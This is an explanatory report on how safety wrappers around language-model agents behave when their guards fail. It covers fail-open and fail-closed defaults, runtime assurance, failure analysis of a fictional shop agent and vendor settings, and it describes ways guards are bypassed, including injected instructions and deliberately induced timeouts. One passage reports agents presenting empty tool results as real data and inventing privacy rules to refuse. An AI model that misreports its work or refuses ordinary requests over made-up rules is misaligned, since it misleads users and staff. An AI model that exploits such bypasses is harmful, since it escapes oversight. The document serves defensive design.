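# How safety wrappers around language models should behave when they fail

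## What a safety wrapper is and where the design comes from

A safety wrapper is the layer of software between a language model and the people or tools its output affects. It contains checks on the model's inputs and outputs, logic that decides what happens when a check flags a problem, a simpler fallback behaviour, and a log. Operators build wrappers because testing cannot establish how a large language model will behave on every input. Many models now also work as agents that call tools such as a payment system or a file store, and a bad tool call can be hard to reverse.

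The wrapper is also software, and it can fail. Its checks sometimes crash, time out or run on stale rules, and some are learned models that make their own errors. Long before language models existed, engineers in aviation, railway signalling and computer security had to decide what a protective device should do when it breaks, and most of the vocabulary for this problem comes from them.

### One request, from message to refund

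Suppose an online shop has a customer-service agent that can look up orders, send messages and issue refunds. A customer writes that a kettle arrived broken and asks for a refund. The language model that will handle the message is the primary model, meaning the model whose inputs, outputs and actions the wrapper checks. A guard is one check inside the wrapper, either a fixed rule or a learned classifier. Before the message reaches the primary model, a guard checks it for prompt injection, which is text that someone has planted to make the model follow their instructions instead of the operator's. The guard returns a verdict of allow, block, or unknown if it can't determine which.

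If the verdict is allow, the primary model generates its output, which consists of a draft reply to the customer and a proposed tool call to refund £38 on the order. One guard scans the draft for other people's personal data. Others check whether this agent may issue refunds and whether £38 is under the limit. The wrapper passes the call to the payment system only after these checks, and the resulting movement of money is the effect. Until then, everything was text that the wrapper could still discard.

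The payment system's response then goes back into the model as input, and it also needs checking because a tool's response can contain text that an attacker wrote. Microsoft's documentation for Foundry, its platform for building agents, lists the same four points for its guards: user input, tool call, tool response and final output.

Tool-call checks can be simple. In *GuardianAgentBench* (2026), a benchmark of the ways agents go wrong, a rule-based guard receives the agent's plan, the proposed call and its arguments, and returns pass, block or corrective feedback, such as a note that a required parameter is missing. The agent may revise and retry up to a set limit, after which the guard blocks the call permanently and alerts a person. Whatever form a refusal takes, the wrapper has to tell the agent about it. *Kairos* (2026), a monitor that can hold an agent's actions until it has checked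 them, does this so that the agent does not continue as if the refused action had happened.

The wrapper also has a fallback, a simpler behaviour that takes over when the wrapper is not allowed to use the primary model's output. In the shop, the fallback could be a fixed message and a place in the queue for human staff. Switching logic determines when the fallback takes over and when the primary model gets control back.

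None of this helps if the primary model's output can take effect by a route that avoids the wrapper. Such a route is a bypass, and ordinary configuration can create one. Foundry lets an operator assign one set of guards to a model and another to an agent built on that model, and the agent's set fully overrides the model's. In Microsoft's example, the agent has violence filters on user input and final output, but not on what it sends to its tools or what they return.

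### Wrong verdicts and missing verdicts

A guard's verdict is wrong when it allows an unsafe item (a miss) or blocks a harmless one (a false alarm). The surrounding program cannot detect these errors at the time, because a wrong verdict looks exactly like a right one. Designers try to reduce such errors beforehand by choosing better guards and thresholds, or afterwards by reviewing the logs.

A guard can also fail to give a verdict. *PolicyGuard* (2026), a filter against leaks of sensitive data through coding agents, has to handle four such cases: the classifier does not answer within ten seconds, the program cannot parse the reply, the network or login fails, or the reply contains a decision value that the program does not recognise. The program can detect all four, unlike a miss, but the wrapper must still send the refund or hold it. Someone must make that choice before the guard fails,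 because no person is watching at that moment and the code follows whatever branch its error handler contains, even if nobody chose that branch deliberately.

Such accidents are common. *When Code Becomes an LLM Call* (Weng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) examined 496 places in 40 popular open-source agent systems where the program calls a language model and acts on the reply. One was an optional policy check in Gemini CLI, Google's command-line coding agent. Before a tool runs, the check sends the planned call and a security policy to a model, which is supposed to allow the call, deny it or leave the decision to the user. Five of the six paths through the code end in "allow", including those for an empty reply, a reply that does not parse and a failed request. Two later guards would block the call if they received an error, but the policy check has already turned every failure into an ordinary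 "allow". STORM, another system in the sample, uses a model to screen the topics that users submit. The prompt calls for only "Yes." or "No.", but the code just tests whether the reply begins with "No", so a lowercase "no" or a refusal to answer approves the topic.

Weng and colleagues found 146 gaps of this type, spread over 30 of the 40 systems. They also traced which gaps an attacker could use. Closing the gap would have narrowed an attack in only one of the 146 cases, and would not have broken the attack in any of them. This analysis covers only attackers and does not measure how much goes through unchecked when a guard is down for an hour.

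*PolicyGuard* blocks in all four of its cases, on the reasoning that a leak is irreversible while a false alarm only annoys a developer. Designers of other systems will weigh these harms differently, but every system needs to keep a missing verdict distinguishable from a real one. Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues (2026), in *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models*, ask that components explicitly report "unknown" or degraded status instead of passing on a possibly wrong answer as sound. The Gemini CLI check loses this information, and no downstream guard can recover it.

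### Words for how things fail

A magnetic lock on a fire exit holds the door only while current flows, so a power cut releases it. This design is called fail-open, and a guard built this way lets an item through unchecked when there is no verdict on it. An isolation valve on a toxic gas pipe may instead be fail-closed, with a spring that shuts it when the power goes out. A fail-closed guard stops any item that has no verdict.

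A fail-silent component either works correctly or does nothing. Auto GCAS, the system that keeps F-16 fighters from flying into the ground, behaves this way. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) lists a requirement that Auto GCAS not attempt an automatic recovery when a subsystem that supports it has failed. Otherwise, a broken navigation unit might cause it to roll the aircraft upside down and pull towards the ground. When Auto GCAS does nothing, the pilot flies on without its protection, so the aircraft as a whole has failed open with respect to ground collisions. Similarly, if a guard in a safety wrapper fails silent, designers still have to decide what the wrapper does without it.

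Fail-operational systems continue to function fully after a fault. For example, an aircraft may carry three identical inertial navigation units and compare their readings. If one reading differs from the other two, the system discards it and the flight continues normally. This requires spare equipment, and it works only if the units do not all fail together.

Graceful degradation is a more modest goal. The system loses function in planned steps, so that what remains is still safe and as useful as possible. Sha (2008), in *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns*, gives the Boeing 777 as an example of a design that allows this. The aircraft's normal flight-control software was new and complex, and it delivered optimised control over a wide range of conditions. The backup was a simpler secondary controller based on the control laws of the older 747, which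 had been in use for more than 25 years. An aircraft that switches to the secondary controller loses some of the optimised control but keeps flying.

Failing closed helps only if the system stops in a safe state, one it can hold without causing harm until normal service returns. An aircraft, for example, cannot stop in mid-air. *AuthGuard-R* (2026) describes a guard for robots controlled by a language model. Ordinary mission actions fail closed on any error, from an expired mission to a crash in the policy checker, but a small set of emergency actions can stay available under a separate policy: stop moving, release dangerous force, return to a marked safe position, and ask a human for help. The paper also warns against letting a controller bypass a crashed guard and run the model's raw action.

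This list omits "fail-safe" because the term has two senses that can require opposite behavior. To a fire officer, a fail-safe door unlocks in a power cut so that people can get out. In computer security, a fail-safe default denies access. Both uses are correct in their own field, so a specification for a "fail-safe guard" without further detail could produce either. "Fail-open" and "fail-closed" avoid this ambiguity because they describe only what happens to the item, not whether that is good.

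### Simplex and runtime assurance

The 777 arrangement is close to a general pattern called the Simplex architecture. Simplex has three parts: a capable controller that nobody has been able to verify, a simple controller that has been verified, and trusted logic that switches from the first to the second when safety is at stake. Hobbs and colleagues list a report by Sha, Rajkumar and Gagliardi (1995), *A Software Architecture for Dependable and Evolvable Industrial Computing Systems*, as one of its sources. The usual reference is Lui Sha's 2001 article, "Using Simplicity to Control Complexity". In a doctoral thesis written under Sha, Crenshaw (2008) described Simplex as a technique for combining two algorithms so that the system has the safety of one and the features of the other.

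Sha explains the idea with sorting. Suppose a programmer has a very fast sorting program that is too complicated to verify, and also a bubble sort, which is slow but provably correct. The fast program runs first, behind a small verified layer that lets it rearrange the items but not add, delete or change them. When it finishes, the layer checks the order in one pass. If the order is wrong, or the fast program exceeds a time limit, bubble sort sorts the list instead. The system is therefore fast nearly all the time and occasionally slow. The output is correct whatever the fast program does, and Sha points out that the proof would still hold if a human took the fast program's place.

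Controlling a machine is harder than sorting, because often nobody can say whether a given command is correct. It is easier to check whether the simple controller could still keep the system stable after the command, so Simplex checks that instead. The switching logic rejects commands that fail this check and allows the rest, even though they may not be correct. This guarantees that the simple controller can still keep the system stable, provided that the controller, the timing and the switch meet certain conditions.

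Simplex is one form of runtime assurance, the practice of keeping an unverified component safe by monitoring it in operation and overriding it when needed. Another form keeps the same controller but adjusts its command by the smallest amount that keeps the system safe. Similarly, a guard can remove a card number from a message and send the rest. The primary controller can also be a person. In May 2016, a student pilot in an F-16 over Arizona lost consciousness in a turn at nearly nine times the force of gravity, and the aircraft fell from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds. Auto GCAS rolled the wings level, pulled up and recovered less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

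Hobbs and colleagues report the high-level requirements for that collision-avoidance system in order of precedence: do no harm, do not interfere, prevent collisions. Preventing collisions comes last even though it is the system's purpose. One pilot said during development that a single false recovery would probably lead pilots to switch the system off, and it can't prevent any collisions once it is off.

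Several groups have applied the pattern to language models. *GURU* (2026), a system for automating engineering work, uses learned agents as the capable controller and validated solvers as the verified one, with a rules engine between them. *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* (2026) argues more broadly that agent safety is a problem of runtime assurance, not just content filtering, because an agent's actions change the world it observes next. The pattern is attractive because the argument that the system is safe should rest on the gate, so that the operator can retrain or replace the model behind it without starting again. *Generator-Independent Runtime Assurance under Partial Observation* (2026) calls this separation, and warns that a widely used way of certifying such gates violates the conditions for it.

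How much of Simplex carries over to language models depends on what the guard has to judge. A refund limit resembles the check on the sorted list, since a few lines of arithmetic can settle it completely. No comparable test exists for whether a message will mislead a customer. *Semantic Quorum Assurance* (2026) describes this limit in its gate for changes that agents propose to cloud infrastructure. The gate reliably enforces the procedure for admitting a change, but the judgement about what the change means remains probabilistic. Simplex also assumes that its switching logic works. Around a language model, the verdicts that drive the switch may come from another learned model on another company's servers, and this difference matters more for failures than the first.

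### Two principles from computer security

Designers of an agent that reads strangers' messages need to consider both faults, which are mostly the concern of control engineers, and people who look for those faults, who are mostly the concern of security engineers. In 1975, Saltzer and Schroeder's *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* collected eight design principles. One of them, fail-safe defaults, is to "base access decisions on permission rather than exclusion". The mechanism denies access by default and lists the conditions under which access is allowed.

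They argue that mistakes are easier to notice when a mechanism refuses by default. A bug in a mechanism that grants permission tends to keep out someone who should get in, and that person complains. A bug in a mechanism that lists exclusions tends to let someone in, which may go unnoticed in normal use. Likewise, a customer will write again if the wrapper wrongly blocks a refund, but won't complain if it wrongly lets one through. Still, Saltzer and Schroeder offered their principles as warnings, not absolute rules, and the fire exit shows why refusing by default does not suit every case.

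James Anderson's 1972 study for the US Air Force introduced the other idea, the reference monitor. This mechanism checks every reference a program makes to data, devices or other programs against a list of what that program may do. It must always be invoked, it must be tamper-proof, and it must be small enough that its analysis and tests can be shown to be complete, since otherwise there is no basis for saying that it works.

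Wrappers struggle with each of these in a different way. A monitor placed where an agent's tool calls go out sees only the actions that the agent declares, as *Kairos* observes, and a script that the agent wrote and ran may do more than the agent declared. *Kairos* therefore monitors at a lower level, where all input and output pass. Saltzer and Schroeder add that checking every access includes accesses during start-up, recovery, shutdown and maintenance. A wrapper is most likely to be only partly working at these times. Making a wrapper tamper-proof means keeping the guards and the path to the tools out of the agent's reach.

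Learned guards do not meet the requirement that a reference monitor be small enough to verify. *Agenra* (2026), a reference monitor for tool calls, has a core with machine-checked proofs, but the operator must still trust the compiler, the tool descriptions and the rules themselves. If a needed rule is missing, the monitor cannot enforce it. A neural classifier has no comparable proofs to check. An operator can make sure that every message passes through it and that nobody alters it, but can only estimate how often it is right.

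### The running example

This report uses the shop with the broken kettle as its example throughout. The shop and its figures are fictional. The shop's agent proposes 100,000 actions a day: 90,000 lookups, 9,000 messages to customers and 1,000 refunds.

| Guard | What it checks | Kind |
|---|---|---|
| Permission rule | whether the agent may take this action | fixed rule |
| Refund limit | whether the amount is under a set ceiling | fixed rule |
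| Personal-data scan | whether an outgoing message exposes someone's private details | pattern search |
| Prompt-injection classifier | whether the text behind an action contains planted instructions | learned model, reached over the network |

The permission rule and the refund limit are short enough for a reviewer to check completely. The classifier is the only guard that needs a network connection, and it can fail in every way that *PolicyGuard* lists while the shop's own machines are working normally. If traffic is even across the day, a ten-minute outage leaves about 694 actions unchecked by the classifier, including about 625 lookups, 62 or 63 messages, and 7 refunds.

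## Listing the ways the wrapper can malfunction

Developers cannot plan for a wrapper's failures until they have listed the ways it can fail. Engineers usually make such a list using failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA). They go through a system part by part, ask how each part could fail, and trace the consequences of each failure. Most of the work is filling in a worksheet, and it is most useful early, while the design is still easy to change.

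The classic text is the US Department of Defense's *Procedures for Performing a Failure Mode, Effects and Criticality Analysis* (1980), which was written for equipment such as aircraft and missiles and explicitly excludes software. NASA Goddard Space Flight Center's *Guideline for Failure Modes and Effects Analysis and Risk Assessment* (2024) covers both hardware and software. Pan, Hong and Xie (2026), in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, apply the method to AI in a table with rows for failures such as drifting input data, poisoned memory and tool timeouts. The table lists an independent gate on the agent's actions as a control that limits the damage from unsafe actions. An analysis of a wrapper also needs rows for the gate itself, because the gate can fail too.

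### How the analysis works

The analyst first draws a diagram of what flows where and which parts depend on which. The analyst then fills in a row for each way each part can fail, listing the cause, the effect, how the operator would find out, what already limits the damage, and what still needs doing. Under the Department of Defense procedure, the analyst records the effect at three levels. For example, if the shop's prompt-injection classifier runs out of memory, the classifier returns nothing, the wrapper must act without a verdict, and the shop either keeps a customer waiting or issues a refund that a planted instruction caused.

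People tend to think only of crashes, so the procedure includes a checklist of less obvious failures. A part may operate too early, intermittently or at reduced quality, or it may fail to stop. A personal-data scan operates too early if it checks a draft that the agent then rewrites. *Guardrail Behavior*, the documentation for the AISIX gateway, explains how a part can fail to stop. AISIX passes requests between applications and model providers. Some chat clients resend the whole conversation with every request, so one old message that matches a rule can block every later message from the user, however harmless.

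NASA Goddard Space Flight Center also has the analyst rate each failure from 1 to 5 for likelihood, severity and detection, and multiply the three ratings into a risk priority number. A failure that nobody will detect, prevent or mitigate gets the worst detection rating, 5. Suppose the shop rates a classifier crash 3 for likelihood, 4 for severity and 1 for detection, which gives 12. A missing refund rule might get 2, 4 and 5, which gives 40. The products only rank the failures, so 40 does not mean three times the risk of 12. Here the missing rule ranks first, though a team that had thought only about crashes would not have put it there.

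Two of the usual ground rules need changing for a wrapper. Analysts normally assume that only one thing has failed at a time, but a broken guard does no harm until an unsafe item arrives. Under the Department of Defense procedure, an analyst who assumes that a safety device has failed also assumes the condition it is there to handle. The shop should therefore ask what happens if a message with planted instructions comes in while the classifier is down. NASA Goddard Space Flight Center excludes sabotage and misuse from its analyses, but the shop has a prompt-injection classifier only because it expects sabotage. It therefore has to consider that someone might cause the outage, or send the unsafe item during it on purpose.

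### Drawing every path from model to effect

The paths are easiest to draw backwards. The analyst lists everything the model's output can change, such as the payment system, customers' inboxes and the staff queue, then traces each one back to the model and writes down every guard on the way.

In the shop, a refund call passes the permission rule, the refund limit and the classifier. Suppose the call also includes a short free-text reason, which the payment provider copies into its confirmation email. The personal-data scan checks outgoing messages, but nobody thought of this field as a message. The agent can therefore put someone's private details into an email that no guard has checked. The note the agent writes for human staff when it hands over a case may have the same problem.

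Real products have such gaps, and a list of enabled guards does not show them. According to *Guardrail Behavior*, AISIX runs no guards on file transfers, whatever the operator has configured, and the usage records do not show the omission. An operator can also define a guard without attaching it to any traffic. The software accepts this as valid and logs a single warning. Deleting a model also leaves a guard unattached if it was attached only to that model. When a request addresses a group of models, guards attached to an individual member do not run.

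Wiring faults deserve attention first because they can hide subtler faults. Boston, Hanson and colleagues (2026), in *Monitoring Agentic Systems Before They're Reliable*, ran an early-stage auditing agent 220 times on 120 bundles of documents. They had planted errors in some of the bundles and knew that the agent's parts did not fit together properly. Their monitors could not distinguish the bundles with planted errors from the clean ones because the agent's structural defects swamped the difference. One integration gap appeared identically in every run, so a search for unusual runs would not have found it. This was a single synthetic test of an immature system, but a guard that was never connected would look normal in the same way, because its readings would never change.

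### Ten failures in the shop's wrapper

The worksheet below sorts the shop's failures into announced failures, which produce an error that the surrounding program can detect, and silent failures, which produce no such error.

| Failure | Kind | Effect in the shop | How the shop would notice | Response required |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier crashes | Announced | No action gets a verdict until it restarts | Refused connections | Return "unknown", alert staff, restart |
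| Classifier times out | Announced | Each action waits, then has no verdict | Timeout errors, slow replies | Return "unknown" at a fixed time limit |
| Classifier is overloaded | Announced | Some actions get verdicts and others do not | "Too many requests" errors | Return "unknown", spread out retries |
| Personal-data scan cannot parse a draft | Announced, if the scan raises an error | The draft has no verdict | Parsing errors | Return "unknown", keep the draft for study |
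| Wrapper reads an error reply as "allow" | Silent | Every classifier failure becomes an approval | More errors at the classifier than "unknown" verdicts in the log | Accept only exact verdict values |
| Refund limit is stale or missing | Silent | The agent pays refunds above the current ceiling | Rule version in use differs from the approved one | Load the approved rules, review recent refunds |
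| No guard reads the refund's reason field | Silent | Private details reach an email unscanned | The drawing shows a path without a guard | Add a guard or remove the field |
| Verdict arrives after the action | Silent | The log shows a block, but the money has gone | Payment time is earlier than verdict time | Make payment wait for the verdict, try to recover the money |
| Personal-data scan blocks every message | Silent | No customer gets a reply | Block rate jumps, customers complain | Restore the last working rules |
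| Queue for human staff is broken | Silent until needed | Customers get the fixed message and nobody answers | Regular trials of the fallback | Repair the queue, open another route to staff |

Where a row calls for "unknown", what happens next may differ between a lookup and a refund.

The same fault can be announced or silent depending on the code around it. Gemini CLI's policy check, for example, turns announced failures into silent ones. Failures in the parsing row can also be silent, as when a scan skips text it cannot read and reports that it found nothing.

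A late verdict is sometimes deliberate. AISIX has a monitor mode, in which guards record what they would have blocked but let everything pass. Operators use it to test new rules on real traffic. If every guard on a streamed reply is in this mode, the user receives the whole reply before the checks run. Monitor mode becomes a failure when somebody forgets to switch the guard to blocking, because the log entries can make it look as if the guard is protecting users.

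Blanket blocking is a silent failure because each block is a well-formed verdict. Customers complain, so it rarely lasts long, but the cause can be hard to find. A guard that blocks whenever its own backend is down produces the same rise in blocks as a wave of attacks, so staff who have only the count of blocks could spend the outage looking for an attacker. AISIX distinguishes the two by labeling each measurement with the cause of the error, or "none" for an ordinary policy match.

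### Why silent failures carry most of the risk

Silent faults let through more unsafe actions than outages do, mainly because they last longer. Suppose one in 10,000 of the shop's actions is unsafe, or ten a day. A ten-minute classifier outage affects about 694 actions, so even if all of them go through unchecked, the expected number of unsafe ones is 0.07. If the wrapper instead treats every reply from the classifier as "allow" and nobody notices for 30 days, three million actions go through unchecked, and about 300 of them are unsafe. Even if only 1% of classifier calls fail and are treated as approvals, about three unsafe actions go through in the month, 43 times as many as in the outage.

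These figures assume that unsafe actions arrive at a steady rate. If an announced failure is visible from outside, attackers can attempt more unsafe actions while the classifier is down, so the failure can do more harm than its length suggests.

A silent failure can also remain in place until another failure occurs. The Department of Defense procedure requires analysts who find an undetectable failure to consider a second failure in combination with it. For example, a missing refund limit may have no effect for weeks while the agent proposes sensible refunds, but if the classifier then overlooks a planted instruction to refund £3,000, the limit won't be there to block it.

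### When the provider is already in trouble

In *Failure Atlas*, Pandey and Singh (2026) catalogued failures in gateways that route requests among several model providers. They classified each failure by the layer of the system where it starts and by whether standard monitoring detects it (loud) or misses it (silent). They searched the public bug trackers of three gateways, kept only reports with a verifiable source and a cause they could explain, and added two failures from their own stress tests. The catalogue has five entries, three loud and two silent.

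Two of the loud entries concern controls, and in both the problem began with the model provider. In the first-hand case, a simulated provider returned a brief error while 100 agents were running at once. All of them retried after the same fixed interval, so they hit the provider's rate limit together at each retry. A quarter of the requests failed permanently.

The other case came from the bug tracker of LiteLLM, a popular open-source gateway. To cap the number of simultaneous requests on an API key, the gateway adds one to a counter when a request starts and subtracts one when it ends. The code that handled provider errors skipped the subtraction, so every error left the counter one too high. Once enough errors had pushed the counter to the cap, the gateway refused all new requests on that key, even though none were running. The user who reported the bug could clear it only by resetting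 the counter by hand.

Pandey and Singh conclude that developers design and test control mechanisms for normal conditions, and that these mechanisms are most likely to fail when the provider is already degraded, which is when operators need them most. Two cases are weak evidence for a general rule, and one of them came from a test harness built to stress retries. The pattern is still plausible, because error-handling code runs rarely, gets little testing, and then runs everywhere at once during an outage. The shop should therefore not treat a classifier outage and a primary-model outage as unrelated rows. If both go through one gateway, a single fault can stop both, and each one's retries will slow the other's recovery. Developers can look for such faults before an outage by injecting provider errors in tests.

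One silent malfunction on the list is a broken fallback. Pandey and Singh were testing a proxy that moves conversations to a second provider when the first one fails. Nearly every conversation continued correctly with five sessions at a time, but with 100, their measure of continuity fell to about 28%. The sessions shared one store of conversation histories and were overwriting each other's entries, so the second provider received fragments of other people's conversations. Every request still returned a success code, and they found the fault only because they were scoring the content of the replies.

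They also argue that silent failures are the most severe kind. Their catalogue can't be used to test this, because they left out a separate severity rating, reasoning that detectability almost entirely determines severity. Bug trackers don't show how common silent failures are either, since people report the faults they notice. A better argument for putting silent failures first comes from calculating how long they last.

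### Verdicts that change with the surrounding text

A wrong verdict is a silent failure too, and a change elsewhere in the system can make wrong verdicts more frequent. Many assistants look up documents related to a question and add them to the prompt, a technique called retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). *RAG Makes Guardrails Brittle?* (She, Peterson and colleagues, 2025) tested how this affects guards. Each guard judged 6,795 harmful queries, seeing each query once on its own and once with five Wikipedia passages added. The passages were harmless and did not change the user's request, so the verdict should have stayed the same.

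The researchers tested three versions of Llama Guard, Meta's family of safety classifiers, and two open OpenAI models prompted to act as guards. On average, the verdict changed for 10.9% of queries, ranging from 3% to 24% across the five guards. Of these changes, 72% turned a correct verdict into a wrong one, which for a harmful query means a miss. When the guards judged models' answers instead of users' queries, 8.4% of verdicts changed. Of 150 such changes the researchers checked by hand, 64% were for the worse. A single passage was enough to cause most of the effect.

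With 1,569 harmless queries, about 14% of verdicts changed, but two thirds of these changes corrected a false alarm. Benign text seems to push guards towards "safe" whatever the query. This failure is unusually hard to notice because an operator who adds documents to the prompt would get fewer complaints about wrongly blocked messages, and might conclude that the guard had improved.

The shop could cause the same failure by letting its classifier read help-centre articles along with the customer's message. This could happen without any change to the classifier, and nothing would raise an error. The percentages do not apply directly to the shop, because these guards screen for harmful content, not planted instructions, and the harmful queries came from benchmarks. But the worksheet should have a row for a guard that reads a kind of text it wasn't tested on, and someone should recheck that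 row whenever the prompt changes.

She and colleagues tried two repairs. Telling the guards to ignore the retrieved documents reduced the number of changed verdicts in several cases, but for four of the five guards, a larger share of the remaining changes on user queries were for the worse. Asking the larger OpenAI model to reason for longer helped by about 0.5 percentage points on queries and 1.5 on answers. With the same setting, the smaller model often used its whole token allowance on reasoning and returned no verdict in around 20% of cases. Unlike the silent failures this repair was meant to reduce, a missing verdict is easy to detect, but this rate would be too high for most plans for handling it.

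### Faults that look like refusals

Failures in an agent's tools can also be mistaken for a guard's actions. In *Guardrails as Scapegoats*, Singh (2026) gave four models 30 routine requests, such as fetching a customer's profile or an account balance. The 12 mock tools always reported success but returned an empty list, a null value, a meaningless code or a record with nearly everything missing. Of 480 runs, 84 ended in errors, mostly because the agent reached the step limit. Another model classified the final replies from the remaining 396.

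In 43.2% of these replies, the agent admitted that it had failed to get the data. In 56.6%, it presented the broken result as a real one, for example by telling the user that no transactions existed. The third label, false safety refusal, was for replies in which the agent blamed a nonexistent privacy or safety rule. Only one reply (0.25%) received this label, and in it the agent cited the limits of its functions without naming any such rule. Singh then repeated the experiment, using a system prompt to tell the agent to prioritise privacy and not to share restricted information, and 15 of 380 replies (3.95%) received the false-refusal label. Nine of the 15 concerned medical records, and none involved financial or stock-keeping tools.

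The large figure depends on a fine distinction between replies: "there is no profile data available" was counted as fabrication, but "I was unable to retrieve the profile" was counted as an honest admission. The first reply may be accurate, since an empty list with a success code can mean that no records exist. There is stronger evidence for the rise in false refusals because it compares the same requests under two prompts, though it comes from 16 replies by GPT-4o and Llama 3 models, which newer models have long surpassed.

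Even at 4%, false refusals can mislead staff who read the shop's records. If the order database starts returning empty results, the agent will tell some customers that privacy rules prevent it from showing their order. Staff who see those replies will assume that a guard blocked the request, and nobody will check the database. Singh suggests flagging any reply that contains policy language after an empty tool result. In the first experiment, this check raised no false alarms, but it missed the one reply labeled a false refusal, which contained no policy language. The shop can also compare replies with the wrapper's log, which records every verdict. If a reply cites a rule but the log shows no matching block, that suggests a fault somewhere else.

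## Choosing what happens when a guard gives no verdict

Several rows of the worksheet end with the wrapper returning "unknown". The wrapper must then either allow the action or block it. Often the guard's vendor has already made that choice through a default setting, and vendors of similar products have chosen opposite defaults.

### What products do by default

Azure, Microsoft's cloud service, runs a content filter on the prompts and replies of the OpenAI models it hosts. If the filter is down or too slow, the request completes without it, according to Microsoft's *Content filtering overview*. The response has the usual success code and finish reason, so a program that checks only those fields cannot detect that the filter didn't run. The only sign is an error object in the filter results, with the message "The contents are not filtered". Microsoft advises developers to check for it.

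Google Cloud's *Integrate Model Armor with Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform* describes a similar policy for Model Armor, a service that screens prompts and responses. The platform continues without screening if Model Armor has an error or is temporarily unreachable, or if Google does not offer it in the region that handles the request. An application that sends its requests to a region without Model Armor runs unscreened until somebody moves it to another region. If the region has Model Armor but lacks the operator's template, which holds the screening rules, the request fails.

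OpenAI's Guardrails library also continues by default, and OpenAI's *Quickstart* calls this "Fail-Safe Mode", using the term in the fire officer's sense, not the computer-security one. When a guard cannot run, the library reports that the guard was not triggered, as it does for harmless text. The documentation gives an invalid model name as an example of such a failure, so a typing error could disable the guard on every request until someone corrected it. In the alternative, "Fail-Secure Mode", the library raises an exception that the calling program can use to stop the action. A guard library from the software-security company Mend has the same switch and also continues by default, but it marks the result as "execution_failed", so the application can tell a missing verdict from a real one.

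Amazon Bedrock, the model-hosting service of Amazon Web Services (AWS), lets a program call a guard separately from a model. According to AWS's reference page *ApplyGuardrail*, a successful reply shows whether the guard intervened. Throttling, an internal fault and an unavailable service produce error codes 429, 500 and 503 with no verdict, so the calling program has to decide what to do. A gateway policy from the integration-software company MuleSoft, which makes this call, waits five seconds by default and then rejects the request, but an operator can set it to let traffic through unmoderated.

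LiteLLM, the gateway with the faulty request counter, can call guards from many vendors. LiteLLM's *Generic Guardrail API* describes an interface that fails closed by default because a guard is usually a security control. An operator can set `unreachable_fallback` to let requests through when the gateway cannot reach the guard, or turn off `fail_on_error` to let them through after any error, including a reply that does not parse. LiteLLM advises turning off `fail_on_error` only where availability matters more than security. The gateway logs each such bypass at its most serious level so that staff can set an alert.

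Other LiteLLM integrations have different defaults. LiteLLM's *Vigil Guard* and *PANW Prisma AIRS* describe guards that block requests when their backend is unavailable, while the guard in *Gray Swan Cygnal Guardrail* lets them proceed. An operator who switched vendors could reverse the policy without noticing. The Gray Swan integration accepts only a number from 0 to 1 in a reply with no error flag. It treats anything else, such as a score that arrives as text, as a failed check and allows the request by default.

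A single guard can have different defaults for different failures. Fiddler, which sells monitoring and guards for AI systems, documents a guard that blocks requests when the gateway cannot reach it but allows them when one of its internal checks times out. Fiddler also warns that LiteLLM versions before 1.91.0 accept the `fail_on_error` setting but silently ignore it. So a configuration file is weak evidence of what a guard will do in an outage.

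### The case for each policy

A service that fails closed is unavailable whenever its guards are. If the provider keeps the shop's classifier running 99.9% of the time, the shop has no verdicts for almost nine hours a year. If the shop fails closed on everything, its agent is also down for those hours.

TrueFoundry's *AI Gateway Guardrails Overview* describes three strategies that operators can choose for each guard. "Audit" lets everything through and logs what the guard would have blocked. "Enforce But Ignore On Error" blocks violations but lets requests through if the guard itself fails. "Enforce" blocks requests in both cases. TrueFoundry recommends adopting the strategies in that order so that an outage at a guard provider does not take down a new application, with "Enforce" for operators who need strict compliance.

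Blocking answers when a guard fails can also hurt people. Suppose a pharmacy's AI assistant explains how to use an inhaler, and its filter for offensive language goes down. Almost every answer would have been inoffensive, and a patient who gets no answer could be harmed more than one who reads a rude word.

Failing closed makes most sense when an unsafe action would be seriously harmful and irreversible. It also tends to shorten outages, because refusals bring complaints, as Saltzer and Schroeder argued, and the complaints lead staff to the broken guard.

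### Comparing the costs

A designer can put rough numbers on this choice. Let *p* be the share of actions that are unsafe among those that need the broken guard's verdict, after the other guards have removed what they can. Let *L* be the average loss when an unsafe action goes through, and *c* the cost of stopping a harmless one. While the guard is down, failing open costs *pL* per action on average, because only the unsafe actions do damage. Failing closed costs (1 − *p*)*c*, because only the harmless ones are worth having. Failing closed is therefore cheaper when

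*pL* > (1 − *p*)*c*, or equivalently *p* > *c*/(*L* + *c*).

For the shop's refunds, suppose *L* is £400, which includes the time staff spend investigating, and *c* is £2 for the delay and the occasional complaint. The threshold is then 2/402, or about 1 in 200.

| Unsafe share of refunds | Cost per refund, failing open | Cost per refund, failing closed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 500 (ordinary day) | £0.80 | £2.00 |
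| 1 in 201 (threshold) | £1.99 | £1.99 |
| 1 in 20 (during an attack) | £20.00 | £1.90 |

On an ordinary day, failing open is cheaper. At a rate of 1 in 500, two refunds a day are unsafe, which fits the earlier assumption of ten unsafe actions a day in total. The classifier's nine hours of downtime a year would affect about 365 refunds, so failing open would cost about £290 and failing closed about £730.

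These totals assume outages last equally long under both policies. If failing open hides a broken classifier for 30 days, 30,000 refunds go through without its verdict, and the expected loss is £24,000. If failing closed prompts complaints that lead to a repair within ten minutes, about seven refunds wait, at a total cost of £14. A shop that wants the savings from failing open therefore needs a working alert for classifier outages.

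The rule leaves out the classifier's accuracy because a broken classifier gives no verdicts. Other guards do affect the threshold. A stricter refund limit reduces *L*, and if the average loss were £38, the threshold would rise to 1 in 20. The shop might then let small refunds through and hold large ones, although an attacker who learned this would ask for many small refunds. Capping the total value of these refunds during an outage would limit the damage.

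*c* is the least stable quantity. A customer may not notice a ten-minute delay, but after three days many will write again or dispute the payment with their bank. If *c* reached £20, the threshold would be 1 in 21 and the rule would start to favour letting refunds through. A wrapper that applied the rule automatically would then release them late in a long outage, when attackers have had the most time to notice it. The fallback should prevent this by asking staff to review the waiting refunds.

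### Guards that fail on particular items

When a guard crashes, every action goes without a verdict, so the proportion of those actions that are unsafe is the same as usual. But if the guard fails on a single action, that action may be much more or less likely than usual to be unsafe, because something about it caused the failure. Attackers can cause such failures deliberately, for example by writing a message so long that the guard times out.

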